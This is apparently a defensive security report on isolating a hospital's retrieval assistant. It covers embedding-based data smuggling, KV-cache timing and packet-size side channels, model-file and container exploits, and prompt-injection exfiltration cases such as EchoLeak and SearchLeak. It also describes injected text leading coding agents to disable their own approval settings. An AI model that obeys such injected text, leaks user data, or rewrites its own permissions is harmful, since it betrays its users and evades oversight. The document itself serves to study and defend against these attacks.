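Someone who can write to the vector database might also use it to smuggle data out. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) describes an engineer who can add documents and copy database backups, in an organization that scans outgoing documents for confidential text. Such scans don't examine vectors, so the engineer could encode data in small changes to the embeddings and take it out in a backup. None of the seven vector databases and libraries that Wanger surveyed had a built-in check for such changes.

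Wanger used three collections: 68 passages of fictional company records, 16,763 medical passages and 10,002 passages from the question site Quora. A separate test used artificial vectors in seven storage set-ups (four versions of FAISS, two of Qdrant and one of Chroma). Five preserved the changes. The other two, both FAISS versions with heavy compression, distorted every vector enough to damage hidden data as a side effect.

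Two standard anomaly detectors then scanned for altered vectors. The table covers the company records. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect detection.

| Change to the vectors | Isolation Forest | One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Faint noise | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Moderate noise | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Same shift added to every vector | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Larger rotation, hiding 256 bytes per vector | 0.60 | 0.92 |
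| Larger rotation, hiding 512 bytes per vector | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Small rotations escaped detection in all three collections with all five encoders tested, and they left search results unchanged, so no user would notice them. They carry less data than larger rotations, which the detectors often caught. One-Class SVM detected a 64-byte payload more easily in the medical passages (0.83) than in the company records (0.58). Wanger attributes this to the larger set of training examples, but the medical vectors were also shorter, so the same payload altered a larger part of each one.

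The detectors were less reliable than they appear in the table. With one encoder, they also missed the default noise and shift. An attacker who knew how a detector worked could make altered vectors look more normal than genuine ones, though Wanger did not test whether those vectors could also carry data. The attack was also limited because the recipient needed the original vectors to decode the message.

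### What the remedies leave open

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identities for ingestion and query | An intruder in the retriever planting or altering passages | False letters that arrive through normal ingestion |
| The user's own identity passed to the retriever | A student nurse benefiting from the retriever's wider rights | Outdated labels, leaks through timing, and false passages the nurse may read |
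| Provenance records | Unnoticed changes to a vector after signing | False text from an accepted source, and changes before signing |
| A second permission check at the source | Use of deleted documents or revoked permissions | False passages, and leaks from the search itself |

None of these experiments tested separate identities alone, so the case for them rests on the principle of least privilege. Separate identities would have obstructed Wanger's engineer, who needed both the right to add documents and access to the backups. If the hospital gives these rights to different people, two of them have to cooperate.

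Passing on the user's identity helps only if the permission check runs where the user can't bypass it. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, a permission check prevented leaks even when the user's own software ran the conversation, but a compromised program could have called the unchecked search instead. Running the conversation on the server prevents this, though it added about three seconds per answer in their test.

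Wanger's proposed provenance system, VectorPin, signs a record of each vector, its source text and the encoder that produced it. Any later change to the vector, even a small rotation, makes the check fail. But an engineer who controls ingestion could have an altered vector signed, so signing has to happen in a step the engineer cannot change. A false letter would also get a valid signature. Recording the encoder's version is useful in routine operation too, because *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that changing the encoder silently invalidates comparisons with older vectors.

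The second permission check runs against the document store just before the model reads the passages, and confirms that each passage still exists and that this user may read it now. Used alone, it would leave out results in the same way as other filters applied after the search. The hospital should therefore filter by the copied labels first and use the second check only to catch recent changes. A doctor who has just gained access to a letter may have to wait for the next index update before the assistant can find it.

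The second check also misses copies. If someone saved an answer based on a letter that was later deleted, the saved answer still exists and has its own access list, so it passes. The hospital could find such copies only if the assistant had recorded which passages each answer used.

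## Measurements of leakage between users of one inference server

After the retriever finds passages the pharmacist is allowed to read, it sends them to the inference server, which may be answering other organizations' questions at the same time. Even if the server never shows one user's text to another, its response times, the size of its encrypted replies and its uncleared memory can reveal something about that text.

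### Why providers share hardware and saved work

A GPU must read the model's weights from memory at every step of writing an answer. Each step takes almost as long for one user as for several, so the server processes requests in batches. Giving each customer a separate machine would leave many expensive GPUs idle most of the time.

Providers also reuse computation across requests. Before generating output, a model processes the whole input and computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. These lists depend only on the token and the text before it, so if two requests begin with the same text, the server can save that text's lists from the first request in a key-value cache and reuse them for the second. According to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), providers describe keeping these entries for between about five minutes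 and 24 hours.

### How a cache hit shortens the wait

Suppose the company that runs the assistant for the hospital and 200 clinics lets them share one cache. An employee at one clinic has a copy of a referral letter and wants to know whether anyone at the hospital has been asking about the patient. The employee submits the hospital assistant's system prompt followed by the letter, and measures the wait for the first word.

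| Time | If the hospital has asked about the letter | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The server processes the letter for a pharmacist and saves the keys and values | The server does not see the letter |
| 10:02 | The clinic employee submits the letter | The clinic employee submits the letter |
| 50 ms later | The first word arrives | The server is still processing the letter |
| 350 ms later | The answer is under way | The first word arrives |

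The 300-millisecond difference is about what Sun and Xiao measured for a text of 4,096 tokens on one type of GPU. The other times are illustrative. The employee learns that somebody who shares the cache recently sent this exact text, but not who sent it or what they asked. Confidential computing would not prevent this, because encrypting the server's memory does not hide how long an answer takes.

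### An audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for this difference at 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They used their own accounts for both the victim and the attacker. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker then sent one that began with the same 4,750 letters. For comparison, the attacker also sent entirely new prompts. Each test collected 250 response times for each kind of attacker prompt.

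They compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. If *F*(*t*) is the share of responses that arrive within time *t*, the test measures

*D* = max over *t* of [ *F*_hit(*t*) − *F*_miss(*t*) ]

For example, if 80 percent of the possible hits but only 10 percent of the misses arrive within 0.3 seconds, *D* is at least 0.7. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if a difference as large as the one they saw had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising without caching. They used a stricter threshold where they ran several tests.

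Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. At three of the seven, a single request from the victim was enough to reveal the sharing, but at OpenAI and Microsoft Azure it took 25. At least five providers made changes after the researchers notified them, such as ending sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its one affected model, an embedding model.

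The other nine providers may still have used caching. DeepSeek, for example, reported cached tokens in its responses, but its response times showed no significant difference. The signal also weakened for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens, so a short question on its own is harder to detect than a long letter.

### Accounts that hide many customers

Most providers now separate caches by account or organization. This doesn't protect the hospital from the clinics if the company sends everyone's questions through one account, because the provider treats them as a single customer.

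*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports cache sharing between customers of OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models. In late 2025, Fahey saw no sharing between accounts when calling OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, but customers using OpenRouter's default service shared a cache at all three. The attacker's requests always hit the cache at Groq, but only 4.8 percent did at OpenAI. Sharing disappeared when each customer supplied their own provider credentials.

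The problem persisted into the following summer. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined 28 of OpenRouter's most used model listings and found sharing between accounts on 12. One tested route showed no sharing, and the other listings gave unclear results or were not tested. Sun and colleagues also tested five open-source gateways that companies use to forward requests to providers. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and all five exposed one customer's cached text to another when customers shared a credential.

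Most of these tests did not need to measure response times, because many providers state in each response how many tokens came from the cache. The company could hide that number from its users, but cached prompts would still be processed faster. It also could not easily give each of its 201 tenants a separate workspace, because Anthropic, which separates caches by workspace, allows an organization only 100.

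### From recognizing a text to recovering it

An attacker who knows only how a prompt begins could try to recover the rest by testing possible continuations one token at a time. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collects the results of three such attacks.

| Attack | Reported success | Requests per recovered token |
|---|---|---|
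| PromptPeek | 95% for whole prompts, up to 99% for parts | 148 to 306 |
| EarlyBird | 89% | About 113 |
| InputSnatch | 43 to 100% across 13 legal subjects | Not reported |

At these rates, recovering a question of 20 tokens would take roughly 2,000 to 6,000 requests, all sent while the entry was still in the cache. Gu and colleagues tried and failed to recover prompts from commercial services. They could not reliably detect one additional matching token, and a single wrong guess invalidates every later one. Each guess also enters the cache, so a repeated measurement may detect only the attacker's own earlier request. They objected that an early version of EarlyBird ran without network delay, relied on knowing what kind of prompts to expect and required clearing the cache between measurements.

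Sun and colleagues have since recovered a short secret through a commercial reseller. They planted eight words, each chosen from four known possibilities, and identified all eight with 258 requests, including the checks. The secret was therefore one of 4⁸ = 65,536 possibilities, or 16 bits, compared with about 33 bits for a random ten-digit patient number. With 2,048 possibilities for each word, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests. The procedure also relied on exact token counts from the provider. They found no stable commercial setting in which they could recover arbitrary text.

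### Busy servers

Other users' requests make response times less predictable. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured this effect by adding artificial traffic to a working server with real users. The gap between response times for cache hits and misses, divided by the spread of the times, fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two programs began sending extra requests. Adding more programs had no clear further effect. A test on a quiet server can therefore make an attack look much more reliable than it would be during a hospital's working day.

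An attacker can use the timing of more than one request to detect a cache hit. When a hit saves the server 70 milliseconds of work, every request waiting behind it also starts 70 milliseconds earlier. Sun and Xiao used this to detect hits from the timing of the attacker's other requests. They replayed a record of commercial traffic on their own server and measured the attacker's advantage, which is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of answering "cached" when it is not. Guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1.

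For a text of 1,024 tokens, with the server at a quarter to half of its capacity, the time of the matching request alone gave an advantage of at most 0.19, while the surrounding requests gave at least 0.98. The first result fits Abu Bakar's finding about the usual signal, but the second shows that a moderately busy server offers little protection against an attack that uses the surrounding requests. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, partly because the server had sometimes deleted the saved text to make room.

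Sun and Xiao also tested a retrieval application much like the hospital's assistant. The attacker had to identify which of four passages the victim's question had retrieved first. The attacker succeeded in 97 percent of cases on an idle server and 85 percent at half capacity, compared with 25 percent by chance. The attacker knew when the victim asked the question and had the exact text of all four passages.

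An attacker who must search through many candidate texts gets more false alarms. By Sun and Xiao's bounds, if 1 candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, a positive result may be right only 14 percent of the time.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, then looked for effects between unrelated requests at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sent either a very long or a short prompt and checked whether other requests sent at about the same time revealed which it was. The prompt's own response time revealed its length, but any effect on the other requests was indistinguishable from measurement noise. The attack through other requests may therefore not work at these services, at least on the routes tested. A company that runs all 201 tenants on one or two servers is closer to the laboratory conditions.

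### Topics inferred from encrypted replies

Someone who controls the hospital's Wi-Fi or internet connection can watch its traffic without being a customer of the inference server. Encryption hides the words of a reply but not the size of each packet, which is the length of its contents plus a nearly constant amount. Many services send a reply a word or two at a time, so the observer sees a pattern of packet sizes and delays.

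A 2024 attack used packet sizes to work out the length of each token, then inferred the words from those lengths. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the attack reconstructed 29 percent of commercial assistants' replies and identified the topic of 55 percent.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to infer only the topic of a user's question. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and times, then tested them on versions of the target question that the classifiers had not seen. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 percent for a perfect classifier, exceeded 98 percent for 17 of the models. It was 82 to 84 percent for Google's Gemini models and 71 to 78 percent for Amazon's Nova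 models.

McDonald and Bar Or projected that, even if only 1 conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, an observer could find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations on 17 models without a false alarm. Their data are too limited to establish this, because with at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model, they could not rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the observer would get about 5 to 20 correct alarms for every 100 false ones. The study also covered only this one narrow topic, and a hospital's questions about different medicines may resemble one another more than questions about money laundering resemble the unrelated questions.

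Providers that McDonald and Bar Or contacted have introduced initial countermeasures. The study tested adding random padding to packets, sending several tokens together and inserting dummy packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. Padding hides packet sizes but not delays, and for GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's service, an attack using only delays scored 84 percent, compared with 91 percent for one using sizes. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) therefore recommends disguising the whole pattern of traffic, which means sending more data or making users wait longer.

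Padding alone need not use much data. Adding an average of 100 bytes to each of 300 packets would make a reply 30 kilobytes larger. Sending the finished reply in one piece would hide the pattern within it, but the pharmacist would see nothing until the whole reply was ready, and an observer could still see the reply's total length.

### Memory left on the GPU

GPUs have a small, fast working area called local memory. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that many GPUs did not clear it between programs, so one program could read what another had left, including data from a language model's replies. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on Nvidia GPUs, even between virtual machines. The hardware or its driver can prevent these leaks by clearing the memory before another program can use it.

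This attacker must be able to run code on the same GPU, which someone who only sends questions to the hospital's assistant cannot do. The risk is greater where a cloud company rents parts of one GPU to several customers.

GPU partitioning reduces that risk by giving each program a fixed share of the processor and memory. Each partition needs its own inference server and copy of the weights. Suppose a model's weights take 16 gigabytes on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Without partitions, 64 gigabytes remain for the key-value cache and other work. Two equal partitions leave 24 gigabytes each, or 48 in total. The two servers also cannot combine their requests into one batch. Partitioning does not protect tenants on the same inference server from each other, because they still share its cache.

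A dedicated machine removes the other tenants. Its main drawback is that the hospital pays for idle time. If the hospital's questions keep the machine busy for 10 percent of the day, the hospital still pays for the other 90 percent. Neither measure hides the pattern of encrypted replies on the network.

### What separate caches cost

Tenants can share an inference server without sharing saved text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) attributes the timing leak to cache keys that depend only on the text and not on who sent it. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, stores text in blocks of 16 tokens and can include a secret value, or salt, in the first block's key:

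*k*₁ = hash(*s*, *b*₁), and *k*ᵢ = hash(*k*ᵢ₋₁, *b*ᵢ) for every later block

Here *b*ᵢ is the text of block *i* and *s* is the tenant's salt. Each key depends on the one before, so the salt changes all of them. The clinic employee's copy of the letter therefore has different keys from the hospital's and never produces a hit. The company has to set the salt itself from the user's login, because an attacker who could choose the salt could use the hospital's.

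| Separation | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A cache for each user, 13-billion-parameter model | 2.3 to 8.9% longer wait for the first word | Chu and colleagues' measurements |
| The same, 70-billion-parameter model | 8.3 to 38.9% longer wait | Chu and colleagues' measurements |
| A cache for each account | 5.5 or 19.8% less throughput, depending on the workload | *Isonomy*, on two servers |
| No reuse at all | 52 to 54% less throughput | *Isonomy*, estimate for 4,096 servers |
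| Shared public opening, separate caches after it | 1.7 to 2.5% higher token cost | *KeyPooling*, model based on recorded conversations |
| Shared cache with delayed hits | 1.6 to 2.3% less throughput | *Isonomy*, on two servers |
| Random delay on every response | 0.15 to 4.9 s longer wait on average | *Where the Savings Go*, to cut the advantage to 0.1 |

The efficiency lost by separating users' caches depends on the application. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small because different users seldom send the same long text. In one set of conversations that Chu and colleagues examined, 25 percent of the saved work was reusable between users and 7 percent within one user's requests. In another, the figures were 9 and 31 percent. Applications that send the same long instructions with every request lose more, and Sun and colleagues estimated that complete separation would make agent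 requests 2.29 to 3.14 times as expensive.

All 201 tenants could avoid most of that overhead by sharing the cached public system prompt and using separate salts from the first retrieved passage onward. This is safe only if the shared part contains nothing private. Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, instead uses automatic checks to decide which text is harmless enough to share. But even when the text is harmless, such as a public guideline on hepatitis C, the fact that a small clinic has just retrieved it may be sensitive. For this reason, Sun and Xiao argue that judging the text's sensitivity cannot guarantee privacy.

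Delaying hits takes less server time than separating accounts in the table. In *Isonomy*, the server uses the saved text but holds the answer until about when it would have been ready without that text. The attacker's advantage fell from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. A user whose request hits the cache gets no faster answer, but the server has more time for everyone else. The delay hides only the request's own timing, so it suits large services where customers cannot detect one another's load. On a small shared server, an attacker could still detect a hit from how long the requests behind it wait.

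Sun and Xiao prove a general limit on such designs. If a system reveals nothing about whether one user's text matches another's, no user can benefit from others' text. If it may leak a small amount *ε* about each of *k* other accounts, the benefit is at most proportional to *kε*. A service with many thousands of accounts might gain a lot from sharing while revealing little about each one. The company has less to gain with 201 tenants and patient letters in the prompts, so a salt for each tenant is the simpler choice.

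## Vulnerability reports from model hosts, inference software and plugin hosts

The clinic employee in the timing attack could only send questions to the shared server. Some companies also let customers upload their own models, which can contain code. A customer may therefore run code on the same machines that handle the hospital's data.

Much of the public evidence about these services comes from vulnerability reports, in which researchers describe how a boundary failed in a real product, usually after the maker has fixed it. Many of the flaws have a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the CVSS standard. The reports show that a failure is possible but not how often failures happen, because researchers choose products they expect to break and seldom write about the ones that withstood their attacks.

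### Why opening a model file can run code

Although a model's weights are only numbers, loading them from a file can run an attacker's code if the file format allows it. Many models made with PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, use Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any function available to the program, including functions that start other programs. The instructions run when the file is loaded, so a hostile file can take over the inference server before anyone queries the model. The model may still answer normally afterward.

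Safetensors, a newer format, stores a model's numbers after a short header that gives the name, dimensions and position of each list of numbers. Nothing in the file can name a function to call, so loading it doesn't normally run code from the file, although the program that reads it might still have a bug. According to Hugging Face, which hosts a very large public collection of models, Trail of Bits has audited Safetensors.

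The safer format covers only the weights. Some models come with Python files or a whole container, which can run code whatever format the weights use. Old models also need converting to the safer format, and *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how an attacker could misuse Hugging Face's own conversion bot to replace users' models. A converter that loads a pickle file in the ordinary way runs any code inside it, so the converter needs a sandbox as much as the inference server does.

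Hugging Face considered banning pickle files but still allows them because many developers use them. It scans uploads and labels the dangerous ones. But when the cloud security company Wiz tested the service, Hugging Face would still run a model that its scanner had flagged. Because the label only warned people who might download the model, other customers relied solely on the sandbox for protection.

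### Customers' models at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP

In 2024, Wiz reported on three companies that ran customers' models on shared machines. In each case, its researchers signed up as ordinary customers and ran their own code, which the services allowed by design.

| Service | Boundary that failed | What became reachable | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, running models | Between a customer's container and the identity of the machine under it | Secrets in the shared system and other customers' models | Stronger separation of the areas that run models |
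| Hugging Face, building applications | Between customers in the store of container images | Other customers' images, to read or overwrite | Hugging Face reports the flaw resolved; Wiz advised requiring a login |
| Replicate | Between a customer's model and a trusted program beside it | Other customers' prompts and results | Fewer network privileges for models; encrypted internal traffic |
| SAP AI Core | Between a customer's program and the internal network | Customers' files and cloud passwords; control of the whole system | Fixes for all the reported flaws |

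Hugging Face's environment for running finished applications was well isolated, but its environment for building them was not. A hospital that tests a sandbox should therefore also test the systems that prepare code for it.

Replicate had put a customer's model and its own control program in separate containers, but the two shared a network connection. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports that this let the researchers interfere with the control program's unencrypted traffic to a queue that held many customers' requests. They demonstrated this on a second account of their own, where they read a prompt and changed the model's answer.

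*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by Replicate's nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, explains how the flaw arose. Replicate's staff knew that the traffic needed encryption but thought network isolation gave them time to add it. They had missed that the containers shared a network. They removed the models' network privileges less than 24 hours after consulting Wiz and encrypted the traffic later that month. They found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

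SAP relied on a filter that limited which internal services a customer's program could contact. SAP blocked the most dangerous settings a customer might choose but overlooked two that let the program get around the filter. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that several services behind the filter required no login, so getting past it was enough to reach nearly everything. The secrets Wiz obtained included customers' passwords for Amazon and Microsoft clouds, which exposed systems well beyond SAP's own. Wiz argues that logins on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February 2024, Wiz got around the fix 12 days later, and SAP had repaired everything by 15 May. Wiz states that no customer data was compromised.

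A safer file format would not have prevented the failures at Replicate or SAP, because both services accepted whole programs from customers. A private account does not remove the danger either, because the customer can let an attacker in by running a poisoned model. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes how a company could download such a model from a public collection and run it on Google's Vertex AI service, where the model could copy the company's other models.

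### Containers that reached the host

A container that uses a GPU needs access to the host's drivers. Nvidia's Container Toolkit provides this access by running a helper program on the host with administrator rights when the container starts. The helper accepted some settings from the container's image, which an attacker may have written. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that this flaw, CVE-2025-23266, let a malicious container take full control of the host. On a shared machine, the attacker could then reach every other customer's data and models.

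Nvidia fixed the toolkit in July 2025, and operators who could not update immediately could disable the faulty helper. Keeping the server off the internet would not have stopped the attack, because it arrives inside the container image. EGI's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025) gave research-computing sites one week to install the fix, apply a workaround or remove the software.

That was one of three serious flaws in the toolkit in 2025. The UAE Cyber Security Council issued an alert about the first, and Openwall (2025) posted a notice about the third.

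| Flaw | Severity | What a hostile container could reach | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | The host's file system | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | Full control of the host | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | 8.5 | Possibly the host, outside the container | 1.17.8 |

Wiz had also found a flaw in 2024 that let an attacker take over the host completely. The toolkit's four repaired flaws might mean that it is unusually weak, or only that researchers have examined it closely. Either way, they show that a small program with administrator rights can undo the isolation of every container it prepares.

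The same kind of failure has occurred without a GPU. In CVE-2024-21626, runc, a program many systems use to start containers, left open a reference to a host directory. Rashidi explains that a crafted container could use this reference to escape to the host's file system. The maintainers have fixed this flaw too.

Wiz concludes that nobody should rely on containers alone to separate tenants, and recommends adding a stronger barrier such as a virtual machine. Firecracker does not support GPUs, so the hospital would need a different virtual machine for its inference server. The hospital could also keep that server on its own machine and run only images its engineers had built.

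### Private channels inside inference servers

An inference server often consists of several programs that exchange data over private channels. Nvidia's Triton, which runs models from many toolkits, passes some of this data through shared memory. It also lets clients supply their own memory areas to save time on large inputs. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reports that Triton did not check whether an area that a client asked to use belonged to the client or to Triton itself. Combined with an error message that revealed too much, this flaw could let an outsider with no login take over the server, exposing its models, prompts and answers.

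Nvidia released the fix, version 25.07, in August 2025, less than three months after Wiz's report. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two more flaws in earlier versions that could let an attacker crash the service remotely. Automated tools had flagged the suspicious code, but an engineer had to work out by hand why it was dangerous.

In the hospital's segmented network, only the retriever may open a connection to the inference server. An outsider would have to take over the retriever before exploiting any of these flaws, whereas on a flat network they could use any infected computer. Segmentation gives the hospital some time to install the patch, though Replicate's experience suggests it should not delay long.

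Large models run on several machines that exchange messages. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* found that several inference servers unpacked these messages with pickle and did not check who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the message channel could therefore run code on the server. The developers had copied the unsafe code from one another, and the affected file in the SGLang server began with a note that it came from vLLM.

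| Software | Flaw | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that each message comes from a holder of a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
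| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete repairs |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system | None listed | No repair |

Switching to a plain data format stops messages from carrying code. Requiring a secret key keeps strangers out, but an intruder who controls one of the machines may have the key and could still attack the others. With either repair, the hospital should still block the channel at its firewall, since users have no reason to connect to it.

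Copied code also weakens the case for layering different products. A company that places one maker's inference server behind another's might expect them to fail independently, but both could contain the same mistake. Here, the shared cause in the earlier arithmetic was a file that one project had copied from another.

### Emails and links that made Copilot disclose data

The failures described so far all involved hostile code, but EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) required only an email. Researchers at Aim Security found that an email from a stranger could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested, to send confidential data to an outside server. The recipient didn't have to open the email or click anything, only ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

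The boundary between retrieved text and instructions failed first. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that three more safeguards then failed: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that limited which sites the answer could contact. The browser rule failed because it permitted a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request. An attacker could potentially obtain anything Copilot could read for that employee.

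Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June, and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot now strips some links and images from outside content. They also recommend marking outside text so the model does not treat it as an instruction. Nasr and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would help little against a persistent attacker, so Reddy and Gujral's advice to control more strictly what an answer can contact seems more useful.

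Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, instead describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks all target systems that have private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would stop this kind of theft. For the hospital's assistant, the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

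A hospital can't always control outbound traffic with its own firewall. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the leak might never have appeared in the records of the user's computer or company network. Egress controls have to be in place wherever the agent runs, so a hospital that rents an assistant has to rely on the supplier for them.

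In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2026-42824. This time the attacker put the hostile text in a link to Microsoft's own site, and the victim had to click it once. Copilot treated the text as a request from the user, and a check on its answer ran too late to stop data from leaving. Until Microsoft fixed the flaw, an attacker could obtain emails, security codes, calendar entries and company files.

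The final barrier, a browser rule, failed much as it had in EchoLeak. The rule permitted Bing, and a Bing service would fetch outside addresses on request. Varonis recommends reviewing every permitted site for such services. A hospital that writes an allowlist should do the same, because a permitted site that forwards requests can give access to the whole internet.

Severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws to repair first. EchoLeak received a 9.3 from Microsoft but a 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that SearchLeak received a 6.5 from Microsoft but a 7.5 from the database, although Microsoft also labeled the flaw critical. The Llama Stack flaw has scores of 6.3 and 9.3. The hospital would learn more by asking which component has the flaw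 and what that component can reach.

### Project files that changed an agent's settings

Coding agents keep many of their settings in the project folder so that a team can share them. This puts part of the system configuration among files that strangers, or the agent itself, may be able to write.

GitHub Copilot's agent could edit project files without asking the developer, including a settings file that could turn off the approval requirement. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* showed that an attacker could use injected text to make the agent change this setting and then run commands on the developer's machine without further consent.

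The blog's author reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it that August. The fixed version of Visual Studio 2022 is 17.14.12. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, records no exploitation. At least two other researchers found the flaw independently, which suggests an attacker could have found it too.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), by two researchers at the security company Check Point, describes flaws in Claude Code that could let a project's settings take effect before the developer had properly agreed to trust the project. Someone who downloaded a stranger's project and opened it in Claude Code could lose control of their machine or the key to their Anthropic account. Exploiting these flaws did not require the model to follow a hostile instruction.

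| What the project could set | Which check failed | Anthropic's repair | Time from report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks, commands that run automatically at certain moments | The opening dialog did not say that they would run without separate approval | A clearer warning | 36 days |
| MCP servers to start (CVE-2025-59536) | They could start before the developer answered the dialog | No server starts before approval | 19 days |
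| The address for requests to Anthropic (CVE-2026-21852) | Requests containing the developer's key could go elsewhere before the developer answered | No requests before the developer agrees | 61 days |

The second and third fixes enforce the right order of events, while the first still relies on the developer to read a warning. The third flaw could also affect the most people, because one developer's mistake could let an attacker steal a key and open files that colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace, even if those colleagues had never opened the project.

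### The files an agent must not write

Suppose an agent has permissions *P*, and its settings file can grant any permission in a larger set *S*. If *P* includes writing to that file, the agent can in effect do everything in *S*, however carefully *P* was chosen.

A similar problem arises when another program runs what the agent has written. Suppose the hospital's assistant may write only to a reports folder, but a nightly backup program, which can read every patient record, runs a script stored there. An attacker who controls the assistant can change the script and gain the backup program's permissions. The sandbox around the assistant doesn't prevent this, because the script runs outside it.

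An agent must therefore not be able to write to the files that set its own permissions or the files that trusted programs later run. Embrace The Red gives examples of both, including lists of MCP servers and files that define build tasks. The post also warns that developers often use several agents in one folder, where each might rewrite another's settings. The rule must cover every agent's settings, or two restricted agents could remove each other's restrictions.

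The first half of the rule is easy to apply strictly. The hospital can keep the settings outside the agent's working folder, under a different user identity, and have the operating system block any change. This also blocks changes made through shell commands, which the rules for an agent's built-in editing tools often don't cover.

The second half is harder because writing programs is a coding agent's job, and a ban on editing build scripts would make the agent much less useful. The scripts could instead run in the same sandbox as the agent, so no trusted program runs them. If they have to run elsewhere, a person should review the changes first, and a staging area like the one in YoloFS keeps the changes from taking effect until then.

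Settings that come with a stranger's project need a related restriction. They could be allowed to remove permissions but not add them. Such settings could then block the agent's access to a folder, but they could not start a program or redirect the agent's requests. This would be somewhat less convenient for teams, since each developer would have to approve shared plugins separately.

### Coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

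The Pwn2Own contest pays researchers to demonstrate previously unknown flaws in current products. Its organizer, the Zero Day Initiative, added a category for coding agents at the 2026 Berlin event, with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor as targets.

Under the entry rules Rashidi quotes, the agent had to encounter something the contestant controlled, such as a webpage, a repository or a media file, while doing a common coding task. The contestant then had to exploit a vulnerability in the agent. Making the model produce forbidden text did not count unless it crossed a security boundary. Attacks that needed the user to turn off the agent's permission checks did not count either.

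These rules make the results more relevant to a careful user than many demonstrations are, because an entry had to get past the protections during ordinary work. An entry could not win just by showing that a model sometimes obeys bad instructions or that an agent without protections can be attacked.

One entry exploited a single flaw in how Codex handled special characters and won $40,000. Two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex were "collisions", the contest's term for attempts that use flaws someone had already disclosed to the makers. Across all categories, the event paid $1,298,250 for 47 new flaws.

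The contest results are no basis for ranking the three agents. Contestants prepare attacks in advance and choose targets partly by the prize and by what they already know, so two successes against Cursor and one against Codex may reflect which products contestants chose to attack. A product with no successful entry might be secure, or it might have flaws that nobody brought a working attack for. The collisions are still a reason to install patches quickly, because they show that different people find the same flaws at about the same time, and some of them may not report what they find.

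## Counts of exposed services and weak policies in the field

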